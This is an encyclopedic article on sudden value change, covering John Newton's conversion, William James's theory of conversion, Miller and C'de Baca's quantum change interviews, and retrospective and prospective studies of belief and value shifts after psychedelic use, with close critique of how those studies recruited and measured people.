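# Sudden value change: quantum change, psychedelic belief shifts and transformative choice

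## What sudden value change means

Sudden value change is a shift in what a person cares about most that happens within hours or days and lasts. Religious converts have described such shifts for centuries. Psychologists began studying them around 1900, and more recently researchers have looked for them in people who take psychedelic drugs. Philosophers ask a related question, which is how anyone can sensibly choose an experience that will alter the values they are choosing by. The same question arises for AI systems that could change their own goals.

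Here, a value is whatever a person or agent treats as important when choosing between options, whereas a belief is about how things are. Two people can agree on every fact about a job offer and still disagree about whether to take it, because they rank money, free time and prestige differently.

### The case of John Newton

John Newton (1725–1807), the English slave-ship captain who became a clergyman and wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", is a famous example of a man transformed by one experience, though the details are less clear-cut. In March 1748, aged 22 and in the habit of mocking the gospels, he was sailing home from Africa as a passenger when a storm tore away part of the ship's side. *The Life of John Newton*, a set of letters he first published in 1764, describes him working the pumps from three in the morning until nearly noon. At about six in the evening he heard that the ship was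 clear of water, and he began to pray. Even then he wished the Christian story were true more than he believed it, and he decided to assume it was true for the time being and keep reading.

He soon returned to the African coast as mate of a slave ship. He then made three voyages as captain to buy slaves, starting in 1750, by his own count in *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade* (1788). In November 1754, two days before he was due to sail on a fourth, he collapsed in a fit. His doctors advised against the voyage and he gave up the command. In *Letter XIII* of the autobiography, dated February 1763, Newton wrote that he never had the least scruple about the lawfulness of the trade while he was in it.

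People use "transformation" for changes in belief, values, behaviour and the story a person tells, without distinguishing between them. John Newton's beliefs began to change during the storm and kept changing for years. The behaviour that matters most to a modern reader is his commanding of slave ships, which he stopped in 1754 for a medical reason.

The change in his values is harder to date. He disliked working among chains and shackles and prayed for a more humane occupation, so he already valued humaneness, though not enough to stay ashore. Rouse, in *John Newton (1725–1807)*, quotes him as later astonished that he had felt no horror at the time; he blamed "Custom, example, and interest". By 1788 he was making a public confession and giving evidence against the trade, but his values may have changed much earlier. The historian John Coffey, in *‘I was an Eye-witness’* (2022), argues from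 close parallels with a voyage of 1748–49 that Newton was probably the penitent Liverpool slave trader whose anonymous account the Philadelphia Quaker Anthony Benezet printed in 1762. Martin, a museum volunteer, reports in the summary *A lecture by Professor John Coffey* that Coffey has also suggested why Newton would have found it difficult to speak out in the 1760s. If Coffey is right, Newton condemned the trade at least 26 years before he did so under his own name.

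Newton's story has since changed in the retelling. William Miller, a psychologist who studies sudden change, uses him as an example in Spirituality & Health's *Anatomy of a Quantum Change* and places the experience on a voyage with a shipload of slaves. In Newton's own account, the ship had been trading for gold, ivory, dyewood and beeswax. Miller's version makes the conversion seem to have been about slavery from the start, though he does acknowledge that the slaving voyages continued afterwards.

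### Abrupt change and reorganization

A value change is abrupt if the person goes from being guided by the old ranking to being guided by the new one within hours or days. Many large changes are more gradual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a long relationship. Neither the first coffee nor the dinner after it changes anyone, but decades later the couple's priorities may differ greatly from the ones they started with. The new ranking also has to last, so a frightened ship's passenger who vows to live differently but forgets the vow in port has felt a strong emotion without undergoing a value change.

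Reorganization describes how broad a change in values is. Suppose someone ranks five things in this order: career, comfort, friends, honesty, faith. If faith jumps to the top and the others keep their order, the four comparisons between faith and the other items flip, while the remaining six stay the same. Career still ranks above comfort, for example. That is a big change in one item. In a reorganization, the other items also change places with each other, so a person who now puts faith first might also have started to put honesty ahead of career. The difference is a matter of degree, but a researcher who asks only about faith cannot tell the two apart, and a person could say "my whole life changed" after either.

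Newton's change over slavery may well have been a reorganization. Nobody can show that it was abrupt.

### William James on conversion

The psychological study of these changes goes back to the American psychologist and philosopher William James, whose lectures on religion were published in 1902 as *The Varieties of Religious Experience*. James observes that a person's ideas cluster around aims, and that at any moment the person acts from one "hot" cluster while the rest are cold. He imagines a US president on a camping trip who has left his official worries behind so completely that people who knew him only in office would hardly recognize him. Nobody calls this a transformation because he goes back to work, but it would be one if he never went back and politics never regained its hold on him.

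James called the group of ideas from which someone regularly acts "the habitual centre of his personal energy". For James, a person is converted when religious ideas have moved from the edge of the mind to its centre and religious aims habitually drive what the person does. This is closer to a theory of values than of beliefs, since the ideas may have been there all along. One case he offers as a model of instantaneous conversion is an Oxford graduate and heavy drinker, who dated his conversion to three in the afternoon on 13 July 1886, when a Bible verse he had read scores of times suddenly gripped him. The next day he came home drunk from the hayfield. By his own account, he lost the desire for drink altogether only after a further act of surrender. Even in this case, certainty and conduct changed in separate steps.

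James explained why the centre can move all at once by comparing the mind to a building that has slowly weakened and stays up out of habit. A shock or a new perception brings it down, and the pieces settle into a more stable arrangement than the old one. In his second lecture on *Conversion*, James added that much of the weakening happens outside awareness. His model was post-hypnotic suggestion, in which a subject carries out an order on waking, has no memory of receiving it, and makes up a reason. Motives could likewise develop unnoticed and then suddenly enter the awareness of a person who feels like a "passive spectator". Alphonse Ratisbonne, a freethinking French Jew, became a Catholic within minutes of entering a church in Rome in 1842, but he had a brother in the priesthood, had agreed half-jokingly to wear a religious medal, and for days had been unable to get a prayer to the Virgin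 out of his head. James thought that people whose minds were less open to such intrusions would convert gradually or not at all.

If James was right, the change is abrupt only in the moment it becomes conscious, and the preparation may have taken years. But preparation outside awareness is easy to propose for any conversion after the fact, so the idea can be tested only where it predicts beforehand who will change suddenly. James endorsed one such prediction from the psychologist George Coe, that sudden change is likely in people with strong emotions, a tendency to involuntary visions or impulses, and passive suggestibility. He acknowledged that psychology could describe the shift in general terms but could not account for all the forces at work in a given case. He judged a conversion by how the person lived afterwards, not by its cause, and he thought that in this respect converts as a class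 were much like everyone else.

### Quantum change and transformative experience

Miller, in *Quantum Change*, recalls searching for psychological research on such episodes and finding very little after James, "not even a name for it". He and Janet C'de Baca, who interviewed people in Albuquerque about their own experiences, called it quantum change, a "vivid, surprising, benevolent, and enduring personal transformation". It may take a minute, an hour or a few days. Miller distinguishes an insightful type, in which a new truth strikes the person with great force, from a mystical type, in which the person also feels acted upon by something outside and greater than themselves.

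A quantum change must endure by definition, so no one can identify one on the day it happens. It must also be benevolent, so a collection of quantum changes excludes harmful changes and cannot show whether sudden changes usually do people good. In *Defining Transformative Experiences*, Chirico, Pizzolante and colleagues (2022) review the concept across several disciplines. They regard positivity as the most questionable feature of the psychological definitions, and they include changes that follow trauma.

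The philosopher L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* uses its title term for an experience that changes a person both epistemically and personally. The epistemic change is learning what something is like when only undergoing it could have taught them. The personal change is a change in their core preferences or values. Paul's central example of both is having a first child. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is probably only epistemically transformative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, since people do not reorder their lives around it. The term is not a synonym for sudden value change, because Paul's definition does not require the change to be quick or pleasant.

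The main difference is timing. Quantum change usually arrives unbidden, and people recognize it looking back, while Paul is most interested in someone who has not yet had the experience and has to decide whether to. The two can overlap, as when volunteers choose to take a psychedelic drug and then undergo whatever the session brings. Not all transformative experiences are chosen. Chirico and colleagues describe a scheme by the philosophers Havi Carel and Ian Kidd, who count Paul's examples as voluntary and add non-voluntary ones, such as deportation to a concentration camp, and involuntary ones, such as a crippling injury suffered while saving a child from a car.

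The problem with choosing in advance depends on the idea of expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If moving to a new city has a 60% chance of going well, worth 10 to the person moving, and a 40% chance of going badly, worth −5, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, which is higher than that of staying if staying is worth 3. Under the standard theory of rational choice, a person should take the option with the highest expected value, but Paul argues that someone facing a transformative experience has no way to assign values to the outcomes, like the 10 and the −5 in this example.

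### How researchers study it

A retrospective study asks people, after an event, to recall how they were before it. For unbidden experiences this is often the only practical method, since nobody knows in advance whom to measure. It measures perceived change, meaning how much people say they have changed, and memory can distort that in a particular direction. James quotes the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who had watched converts closely. Edwards wrote that their experience began as a confused chaos, but that they then dwelt on the parts that matched the steps their church expected and let the rest fade, until the memory fitted the scheme. This makes it hard to interpret John Wesley's report, also in James, that 652 London Methodists had all told him their deliverance from sin was instantaneous, since their movement expected it to be. In 1788, more than 33 years after his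 last voyage, Newton warned that he might no longer be able to separate what he had seen from what he had only heard. Retrospective studies also tend to reach the people who have a change to report.

In a prospective study, researchers measure the same people before and after an experience, so they do not have to rely on participants' memories. This does not establish what caused any change. Researchers can rarely schedule a spontaneous upheaval, so they tend to recruit people who already plan to do something such as attend a retreat or take a drug. Someone who signs up for a retreat may already be changing their life, and might have changed just as much without it. Some participants also drop out before the second measurement. If those whom the experience disappointed drop out more often, the average among the rest will make the experience look better than it was.

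Randomized trials test for cause by assigning the experience at random. With enough participants, the groups should start out alike on average, including in how ready they are to change, so a later difference between them points to the treatment or to something that came with it. But no one can assign people to a storm at sea or a voice from heaven. Trials also compare averages, which can hide a large change in one person. Newton's whole ship went through the same storm, but he wrote in *Letter IX* that no one else on board had any sense of God's hand in it, so a group average would have shown almost nothing even though his own life was upended. In psychedelic trials, the source of error most often left uncontrolled is expectation. Participants can usually tell whether they have received a strong dose or a placebo, and a person who hoped for a new outlook and knows they got the real drug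 has a reason to report one whether or not the drug produced it.

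## What people report afterwards: interviews and retrospective surveys

### Miller and C'de Baca's interviews

Miller and C'de Baca found their quantum changers by asking in a local newspaper for stories of unexpected personal transformation. The number of replies astonished them. The study began in 1992, and the team interviewed 55 people for hours at a time, according to Peat's *Leaving 'bah humbug' behind* (2022), a University of New Mexico article based on a conversation with Miller. Most of them had told nobody, or only one or two people, about the experience, which had happened an average of 11 years earlier.

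The participants also filled in a questionnaire. *Making Sense of Sudden Personal Transformation* (Ilivitsky, 2011), a master's thesis at the University of Victoria in Canada, compiles the published results. All 55 participants reported a profound change that happened, or at least began, within a relatively short time. The experience lasted from less than a minute to several days, and 64% said it took under 24 hours. Some 95% said that their whole life had changed, and 96% that it had changed for the better. During the experience 87% felt that they had learned an important truth, 78% felt relief and 56% felt at one with everything around them.

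According to *The Landscape of Quantum Change* (Miller and C'de Baca, 2001), the new realization in the insightful type of quantum change tends to grow out of the life the person was already leading. When asked what had stayed the same, one participant mentioned their compassion for other people and their work as a nurse. People who had the mystical type are more likely to remember exactly when and where it happened. One woman heard a voice telling her she didn't have to do that any more, and she understood that she could give up alcohol. By her account, she stopped that day and never wanted a drink again. Miller and C'de Baca think the cases cluster towards two ends of a continuum, with a few in the middle that fit neither label. They also note that most mystical experiences change nothing and fade within hours or days. One man told them he had been through something incredible but still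 procrastinated and took his family for granted.

Some of the changes were painful. One woman had always held that good and evil were matters of individual perception. Afterwards she began to sense evil as something real, and was sad about the people she thought she had misled. She also felt guilty about living with her boyfriend, which had not bothered her before. This is one of the clearest changes in values among the cases Miller and C'de Baca quote, since the living arrangement itself had not changed. They write that their interviewees had no doubt that the net effect was very positive. On the questionnaire, 96% called the change positive, which leaves about two people who did not.

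Three-quarters of the participants (76%) felt that the experience came from outside themselves, and Miller writes that none claimed to have brought it about. In their book, Miller and C'de Baca report that it took more than four out of five people completely by surprise, but Ilivitsky points out that the questionnaire figure in their 1994 report was 58%. Another 27% had been expecting or hoping for something of the kind. Almost a third were praying just beforehand, a third had someone guiding them through it, and 13% were trying to have a special experience. Ilivitsky concludes that the researchers often put their zeal for a little-known phenomenon ahead of their data. The 58% is probably the better figure, because it comes from tabulated answers to a fixed question. Surprise is part of the definition of quantum change, so about two in five of the original cases do not clearly meet the definition.

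The questionnaire results also only partly support the popular idea that people change like this when they hit bottom. Participants recalled more bad events and fewer good ones in the preceding year than published norms would predict, and 56% remembered being upset just before the experience. But 46% said it happened during routine, everyday events. Nobody knows whether the people who were calm on the day had been in distress months earlier.

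### The ranking of 50 values

The researchers gave participants a list of 50 values and asked which had mattered most to them before the experience and which mattered most after it. Spirituality rose the most, from the bottom third of the list to first place among men and third among women, according to Miller's summary in Spirituality & Health. Men's rankings of achievement, adventure, comfort, fame, fun, power and being respected dropped steeply. Women had ranked these low to begin with, and their larger drops were in fitting in, faithfulness to others, safety and self-control. Family stayed high for both sexes, but it rose for men and fell for women. The Red Deer Advocate column *life enjoys taking us by surprise* lists the men's top five values before the change as wealth, adventure, achievement, pleasure and the respect of their peers.

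Miller describes this as a value system turned upside down. Completely inverting a list of 50 values would reverse the order of all 1,225 pairs. If spirituality alone had risen, from 40th place to first, only 39 pairs, or about 3%, would have reversed, and each value it overtook would have dropped one place. Men's rankings of achievement, fame and power fell too steeply for spirituality's rise alone to explain. The values were therefore reorganized, but the change fell well short of an inversion because family ranked near the top both times.

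This holds for the group average, which would not show whether two men who both moved spirituality to the top agreed about anything else. Ilivitsky also notes that Miller and C'de Baca did not report the ranking task's reliability, meaning how similar people's rankings are if they do the task twice. With 50 items, the order in the middle of the list may depend partly on chance. Chance could account for some of the smaller moves, but it is a poor explanation for a jump from the bottom third to first place across a whole group.

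A more serious problem is that the participants made both rankings after the event, knowing that the study was about transformation. An average of 11 years had passed, so they also had to separate the effects of one day from those of ordinary life since then. Someone who ranked fun and adventure lower at 45 than at 30 may have changed because of age rather than the event.

Miller also observes that the participants were far more alike after the change than before it. Quantum change may draw different people towards one set of values, but the way the researchers found participants could also have produced this pattern. People who answer a newspaper request about personal transformation share parts of their present outlook, such as seeing their lives as transformed and wanting to talk about it. Their earlier outlooks may have had little in common, so a group chosen this way will tend to look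 more uniform after the change than before it.

Ten years after the first interviews, when the experiences were about 20 years old, the researchers interviewed 30 of the 55 people again. The other 25 were ill, had died or could not be found. Of the 30, 97% (29 people) said that the changes had continued. For the original group, the figure could be anywhere from 53% (29 of 55), if the changes had worn off in everyone the researchers missed, to 98%, if they had worn off in none of them. Some people described a single transformation and others the start of a lifelong process. Miller told Peat that the change had not reversed. The follow-up measured perceived change, and most of those interviewed still thought of themselves as changed.

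### The Johns Hopkins surveys

In August 2020, researchers at Johns Hopkins University began an online survey that recruited people who attributed changes in their beliefs to a psychedelic experience. Respondents picked the experience they felt had changed their beliefs the most. They then rated how much they had agreed with a series of statements about a month before the experience and about a month after it, and how much they agreed at the time of the survey. The scale ran from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

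*A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness* (Nayak and Griffiths, 2022) covers the first 1,606 usable responses. Two-thirds of respondents were men, 89% were white and 69% lived in the United States. About half had taken psilocybin mushrooms and a third had taken LSD, on average eight years earlier. The paper is about mind perception, meaning how far a person attributes conscious experience to other beings and things. The table gives the percentage who agreed to any degree with some of the statements.

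| Statement | Before | After | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am capable of having conscious experience | 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Other human beings are | 78% | 94% | 95% |
| Some four-legged animals are | 59% | 79% | 82% |
| Some insects are | 33% | 57% | 60% |
| Some fungi are | 21% | 56% | 62% |
| Plants are | 26% | 61% | 64% |
| Inanimate natural objects, such as rocks, are | 8% | 26% | 29% |
| Man-made objects, such as chairs, are | 3% | 15% | 17% |
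| The universe is conscious | 34% | 80% | 82% |
| People have free will | 74% | 74% | 73% |
| Breaking a mirror brings bad luck | 10% | 5% | 4% |

The increases for plants and fungi are very large, and the "now" column nearly matches the "after" column. Nayak and Griffiths take this as evidence that the changes lasted. But each respondent filled in all three columns in one sitting. Someone whose belief in conscious plants had faded after two years would also have had less reason to volunteer for a survey about changed beliefs.

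In the first row of the table, one respondent in five did not agree that they had been capable of having conscious experience a month before the trip. This is odd, because hardly anyone doubts this about themselves. Some respondents may have come to use "conscious" in a loftier sense, and others may have lowered their "before" rating to show that something had changed. In both cases, the "before" column does not record what they would have answered at the time. The true change on that item must have been close to zero, yet agreement rose by 17 points, which gives a rough idea of the size of the error. The 20-point rise for four-legged animals could be mostly the same kind of error. The 35-point rises for plants and fungi are harder to explain this way, though the size of the error may differ between items.

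Nayak and Griffiths acknowledge that respondents may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted. They reply that belief in free will did not change, even though other research links free will to the attribution of consciousness. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that people raised all their ratings. It is a weaker answer to the suspicion that people reported what psychedelics are popularly supposed to do, because the popular account includes a lot about a living universe and very little about free will or superstition. Superstition also had almost no room to fall, since only 7% to 10% agreed in the "before" ratings that black cats, broken mirrors or the number 13 bring bad luck.

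People who scored higher on a questionnaire about mystical experience reported larger increases in mind perception. This correlation may not reveal the cause, because the two measures overlap. One questionnaire item covers awareness of a living presence in all things, and another covers certainty of having encountered ultimate reality. Nayak and Griffiths describe a greater attribution of consciousness as the predictable outcome of an experience with those features.

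The survey stayed open until July 2021 and ended with 2,374 respondents and 45 belief statements. Johns Hopkins Medicine summarized it in *Johns Hopkins Researchers Explore the Concept of Belief Changes* (2022). This second publication includes the respondents from the first, although people often cite the two as separate findings. The almost identical figures for plants and insects are therefore unsurprising and should not count as a replication.

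The larger publication covers a wider range of metaphysical beliefs, which are beliefs about the basic nature of reality, mind or free will. The share of respondents identifying as non-believers fell from 36% to 13%, and agnostics fell from 35% to 28%, while believers in a God, higher power or ultimate reality rose from 29% to 59%. Agreement with a statement of physicalism, the view that everything including the mind is physical, fell from 45% to 16%. The researchers grouped most of the statements into five categories and calculated an effect size for each, measured in standard deviations, where 0.5 usually counts as medium and 0.8 as large. Belief in a separable mind, in paranormal and spiritual things, and in the consciousness of mammals and of non-mammals rose by between 0.72 and 0.90, while superstition fell by 0.18.

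Agreement that everything that ever happened had to happen exactly as it did rose from 31% to 50%, while belief in free will stayed at 73%. These results are hard to reconcile. Some philosophers hold that determinism and free will are compatible, but it seems unlikely that a fifth of the sample adopted that view. Perhaps people read "had to happen" as "was meant to happen", which is a different and more comforting belief. If so, the increase reflects a change in how people felt about their lives rather than a greater belief in determinism.

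Almost all of these statements are about beliefs, and a person can come to think that trees are conscious without treating them any differently. Two items come closer to values. Agreement that life has a hidden or deeper purpose rose from 49% to 85%, and agreement that the scientific method is the most effective way to understand the universe fell from 68% to 44%. Neither measures what these people now put first when they have to choose, which Miller and C'de Baca tried to find out with their 50 values.

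### Distressing changes

Miller and C'de Baca defined quantum change as benevolent, and the Hopkins researchers asked mainly about what people believed, so neither group is likely to have learned much about people whose old outlook collapsed with nothing to replace it. Argyri, Evans and colleagues (2025) sought out such people for *Navigating groundlessness*, a study of ontological shock. The term comes from the theologian Paul Tillich, and researchers now use it for the disorientation people feel when an experience contradicts what they took reality to be.

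Argyri and colleagues started from an earlier survey of 608 people who had had difficulties lasting more than a day after taking a psychedelic. In that survey, 102 people (17%) had written about struggling to make sense of existence. The researchers interviewed 28 of them in 2023, for 40 to 95 minutes each, and kept 26 interviews. They counted a drug as psychedelic if the participant did, so a few cases involve cannabis or MDMA.

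The changes went in several directions. Eight of the 26 moved from an atheist and materialist outlook to a spiritual one, the same pattern as in the Hopkins data. Four gave up a traditional idea of God for something more mystical or magical. Two became more scientific and sceptical as a way out of the crisis, and four lost their faith in psychedelics, which had been central to their spirituality. Some of the changes went beyond belief. A participant with the pseudonym Adrienne began the COVID-19 pandemic as an atheist dominatrix and ended it taking vows as a Buddhist nun. Another, Cal, had been thinking of becoming a rabbi before smoking cannabis at a party, unaware that someone had laced it with the psychedelic DMT. Cal later became a Wiccan priestess, and thought this was partly because no higher power had come to help.

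Many participants had a very hard time. Fifteen felt that they or the world were not quite real, twelve could not stop trying to work out what the experience had meant, and twelve called it traumatic. Eleven reported severe disruption to work or study, and five described hopelessness or suicidal feelings. Eight grieved for the person they used to be. One of them, Elijah, wanted to go back to how he was before he had "all this knowledge".

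That grief matters for any theory of value change, because it means a person can come out of a transformation with a changed outlook and still think the old self was better off. Miller and C'de Baca compare quantum change to a one-way door, and write that people who have gone through it would not care to go back. Elijah also felt that he could not go back, but he wanted to. Argyri and colleagues ask, too, how anyone could give informed consent to a change this hard to foresee.

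Things improved for many of them. Nearly all found help in practices that brought their attention back to the body, such as yoga, swimming or walking barefoot, and twenty-two mentioned support from other people. Some did better once they stopped looking for an explanation, while others were relieved to find one. Fourteen described personal or spiritual growth by the time of the interview, twelve said they had become more compassionate or more willing to help others, and ten were content with how they had come to terms with the experience.

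A study with the same lead author, *Learning from boundlessness* (Argyri, Fraser and colleagues, January 2026), recruited more broadly. It advertised on social media for people who had experienced significant and long-lasting changes from psychedelics, and the advertisement said that these could be positive or negative. Of the 90 people who completed the questionnaire, 58 (64%) called their transformation positive overall, 22 (24%) called it mixed, 4 (4%) called it negative and 6 did not answer.

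Some people who called their transformation positive had also had distressing experiences. On a checklist of experiences following their psychedelic use, 76% ticked a renewed sense of wellbeing, but 48% ticked questioning whether reality was real, 44% unexplained fear or anxiety, and 36% paranoia. Forty people reported unexplained fear or anxiety, and only 32 either gave an answer other than "positive" or didn't answer, so at least eight had felt this fear or anxiety and still called the transformation positive. A single overall rating does not show such experiences, and neither would the 96% in Miller and C'de Baca's study.

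Asked in an open question whether their understanding of themselves had changed, 42% of the respondents described greater self-insight, 24% more compassion, and 23% a shift in purpose or values. The last figure is not comparable with the complete overhaul of values that Miller describes, because Miller and C'de Baca showed every participant 50 values, whereas these respondents had to bring up the subject themselves. Someone who did not mention values may still have changed them.

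### Who answered, and what they remembered

None of these studies can show how often sudden value change happens, because each one recruited people because they had changed. The Hopkins researchers turned away 264 of the first 4,997 people who agreed to take part, because they had not had a belief-changing experience. But those 264 had responded to an invitation that already asked for changed beliefs, so their number doesn't show how many psychedelic users keep their beliefs. If a million people had taken a psychedelic, there would be more than enough potential respondents to fill the survey whether 1% of them (10,000 people) or 50% had changed their beliefs.

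Recruitment also affects how positive the reports are. Argyri and colleagues heard accounts of terror and grief when they recruited from a pool of people with lasting difficulties. The accounts were mostly positive when they advertised for people with lasting changes, though they warn that psychedelic enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply. The shares who wrote about existential struggle (17%) or called their transformation negative (4%) are therefore not estimates of the risk of taking a psychedelic. For her own interviews with three people, Ilivitsky excluded anyone whose friends and family saw the change as negative. She also points out that McDonald's reasoning was circular, because he used a history of anxiety, depression and inner turmoil as one criterion for choosing people to interview about their epiphanies, then reported that all of them had such a history.

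The studies cannot establish a cause either. They have no comparison group of similar people who did not have the experience, and participants often had other major things happening in their lives. Only two of the 26 participants in the ontological-shock interviews reported no significant personal difficulties beforehand, and many were between jobs, under strain or hoping for drastic change. All three of Ilivitsky's participants were in a life transition, miserable, exhausted and at a breaking point, and had support from other people. They credited their transformation to a formal activity or ceremony together with something outside their conscious control. They may be right, but the interviews cannot show whether they would have changed without the ceremony. Ilivitsky cites the psychologist Roy Baumeister, who argued that people may credit a chance incident with a change that would have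 happened anyway.

In the psychedelic studies, it is also hard to tell which experience produced the reported changes. The Hopkins respondents had taken psychedelics 21 times on average, and fewer than half said the experience they described was the first to change their beliefs. Only 7 of the 90 people in the 2026 study reported just one transformative experience. Johns Hopkins Medicine writes that a single psychedelic experience "increased" a range of beliefs, but a survey of this kind can't support that causal claim.

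The "before" score is also a problem, because people give it from memory after they have changed. Suppose a woman now agrees that plants are conscious and rates this +2. She has no record of what she thought nine years ago and may never have considered the matter, so an honest rating might have been 0. But she is sure that the trip changed her and infers that she must have disagreed before it, so she puts −2. She has then reported a change of four points when the real change was two. She is not being dishonest, and a larger sample would not correct the error if most people reason as she does.

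Memories of the experience itself also change. In the 2026 study, 54% said that their understanding of it had changed over time, and only 26% that it had stayed the same. Miller and C'de Baca's participants may have been partly protected from this because they had mostly kept their stories to themselves, unlike converts whose congregation tells them what a conversion should look like. But this also gave other people less chance to correct any errors.

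Bardi and Goodwin say in *Dual Route to value change* that comparing matched groups of people at different times is somewhat valid, but weaker than measuring the same people repeatedly. Asking people to rank the values they held 11 years ago is weaker than either method, because nobody measured their values at the time.

Interviews and retrospective surveys are well suited to finding out what people say has changed and how they describe it, including changes a researcher might not have thought to ask about. For the women in Miller and C'de Baca's study, family became less central as spirituality became more important, and some people mourn the self they have lost. People who feel transformed by a psychedelic tend to report the same few shifts, towards belief in a conscious universe and away from physicalism, much more often than the reverse. To find out whether those shifts really happen,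 researchers can ask the same questions before people take the drug. At least one study that did so found almost no change in belief.

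## Surveys that measure beliefs and values before and after

In at least three surveys, researchers asked people the same questions before and after they took a psychedelic. Two were about metaphysical beliefs and seem to contradict each other, while the third was about values. None relied on participants' memories, but all of the participants had already decided to take a drug.

### Beliefs before and after a ceremony

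For *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (2021), Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues surveyed people who planned to take a psychedelic at a ceremony, retreat or other guided session. Participants answered questions roughly a week before the session, then four weeks and six months after it. *Psychedelic Communitas*, a 2021 paper led by Hannes Kettner, describes the same group. Their average age was 44, 40% had never taken a psychedelic, and 80% planned to take psilocybin mushrooms or truffles. The researchers advertised on psychedelic forums and in newsletters, and asked retreat centres to tell their clients about the study.

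The main before-and-after tests cover only 122 of the 866 participants. That number comes from the tests' 121 degrees of freedom, which in this type of test is one fewer than the number of people.

The researchers combined nine of the questionnaire's 13 statements into a score for non-physicalist beliefs. Respondents score higher if they agree that there is another realm beyond the physical world that people can visit, that mind or soul is a fundamental quality of everything in the universe, or that mind and body belong to two separate realms. They score lower if they agree that the mind is just a physical function of the brain.

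The average score rose by d = 0.33 at four weeks and 0.46 at six months. Among the 53 people who had never taken a psychedelic before, the rises were 0.53 and 0.73.

These effect sizes are less impressive than they look. Timmermann and colleagues calculated d by dividing the average change by how much people's changes varied, as shown by their test statistic of 3.66, which is almost exactly 0.33 × √122. Dividing by how much people's beliefs varied would usually give a smaller number, because people tend to differ more in their beliefs than in how much those beliefs change. If scores before and after correlate at about 0.75, as another analysis in the paper suggests, this second method gives a four-week d of about 0.23, which is small.

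Most of the change came from people taking psychedelics for the first time. The 69 people who had taken them before shifted only about a quarter as far at four weeks and a third as far at six months, as estimated from the published confidence intervals.

Timmermann and colleagues also measured fatalism, the belief that fate determines what happens. It rose by 0.25 at four weeks and had fallen back by six months. They suggest that psychedelic culture keeps reinforcing ideas about other realms but does much less to reinforce fatalism. The first-timers presumably had the least contact with that culture, yet their fatalism was still up by 0.39 at six months, which fits poorly with this explanation.

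The researchers also sorted people by whether they had agreed most strongly with materialism, dualism or idealism (the view that everything derives from mind) before the ceremony. More than half of the materialists later left that group, mostly for dualism or for no clear preference. Some would have left anyway, because a person whose top answer beat the next by a single point can change group by answering one question slightly differently. Of the dualists, 37% also moved to no clear preference. But only the materialists left their group at a statistically significant rate, so some of their movement may reflect a real change in belief.

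### Emotional synchrony and peer conformity

Timmermann and colleagues built a path model, a set of regressions arranged in the order the researchers think the causes operate, to find out what predicted the shift. They expected three features of the session to matter: the strength of the visual effects, the strength of any mystical experience, and emotional synchrony, meaning how far people felt they shared their emotions with the rest of the group. Participants rated all three the day after, and only emotional synchrony stayed in the model.

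In the model, women, younger people and people who easily become absorbed in an experience tended to feel more synchrony, as did those who already felt at one with the group a few hours before the session. Greater synchrony predicted a larger shift away from physicalism four weeks later. The strength of this link depended on how readily participants go along with other people (peer conformity), which they had rated before the ceremony.

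The obvious interpretation is that some participants picked up their new beliefs from the people around them. If so, a ceremony run by committed physicalists might have moved people the other way, or not at all. But nobody measured the facilitators' beliefs or checked whether participants moved towards the average view of their group. Timmermann and colleagues call the failure to measure the surrounding views an oversight.

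The effects of the group are also hard to separate from those of the drug experience. In *Psychedelic Communitas*, feelings of equality and belonging in the group correlated at 0.76 with emotional synchrony and at 0.60 with mystical experience. When predictors overlap this much, a small difference can determine which one stays in a model, and a different one might drop out in a new sample. The path analysis was exploratory, so it supports testing whether the group influenced the shift more than it supports concluding that the group caused it.

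### Adverts that did not mention beliefs

*Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status* (Nayak, White and colleagues, 2024) found almost no change in belief. The survey recruited people who were about to take psilocybin outside a laboratory. Its adverts mentioned mindset, dose and setting but not beliefs, so they gave people who expected their beliefs to change no particular reason to sign up. At the start 7,989 people responded, and 657 of them remained two to three months after taking the drug.

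Participants rated their agreement with four statements about metaphysics on a scale from −3 to +3, as in the Hopkins survey. Agreement with materialism was −1.07 before psilocybin, −1.13 two to four weeks after, and −1.05 at the last follow-up. Agreement with idealism and dualism did not change significantly either. Agreement with determinism rose slightly, from −0.07 to 0.15.

Religious outlook hardly changed. Non-believers went from 24% to 25% of the sample, and believers from 46% to 47%. In the retrospective Hopkins survey, which involved some of the same researchers, non-believers had fallen from 36% to 13%.

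Mind perception did rise among the 255 people who answered those questions all three times. The average rating for whether some insects can have conscious experience rose from 0.85 to 1.38, for plants from 0.64 to 0.95, and for fungi from 0.67 to 1.11. The average for rocks rose from −1.19 to −0.90, which means people still disagreed on average, but less firmly. These effects were small, and the largest, for insects, was about a third of a standard deviation.

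The survey also helps to settle a doubt about the Hopkins "before" ratings, in which a fifth of respondents did not agree that they themselves had been capable of conscious experience. Nayak and colleagues' participants rated this item 2.62 out of 3 on average before taking psilocybin. Their starting ratings across the questions on consciousness were higher than those the Hopkins respondents remembered, and fairly close to the Hopkins "after" ratings. Nayak and colleagues think that memory may have lowered the remembered ratings, or that people with lower starting points were more likely to answer an advert about changed beliefs. The second explanation cannot easily account for the item about one's own consciousness, which hardly anyone rates low when asked at the time, so memory probably did exaggerate the changes.

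The prospective survey also did not replicate the retrospective finding that Hopkins respondents with stronger mystical experiences reported larger increases in mind perception. The strength of the mystical experience did not predict change on any of the 15 measures.

First-time users again changed more. By the last follow-up, their agreement with materialism had fallen by 0.27 standard deviations, and they agreed more that the universe is conscious, but they had also moved slightly towards atheism. The materialism and atheism results come from exploratory tests that the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, so they need repeating. If they hold up, a first psychedelic experience can make people doubt that everything is physical without making them religious.

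### Twelve values, one week and four weeks later

Calder, Diehl and colleagues (2026) asked about values directly in *Changes in neuroticism and values after naturalistic use of psychedelics and MDMA*. They recruited through psychedelic organizations and forums for a study of "how psychedelics affect people", without telling participants that it would cover values. Of the 96 people who answered before taking the drug and at least once afterward, 74 answered at one week and 58 at four weeks. They were experienced users, with a median of 12 previous trips. Most took psilocybin, LSD or another classic psychedelic, and 14 of the 74 who answered at one week took MDMA.

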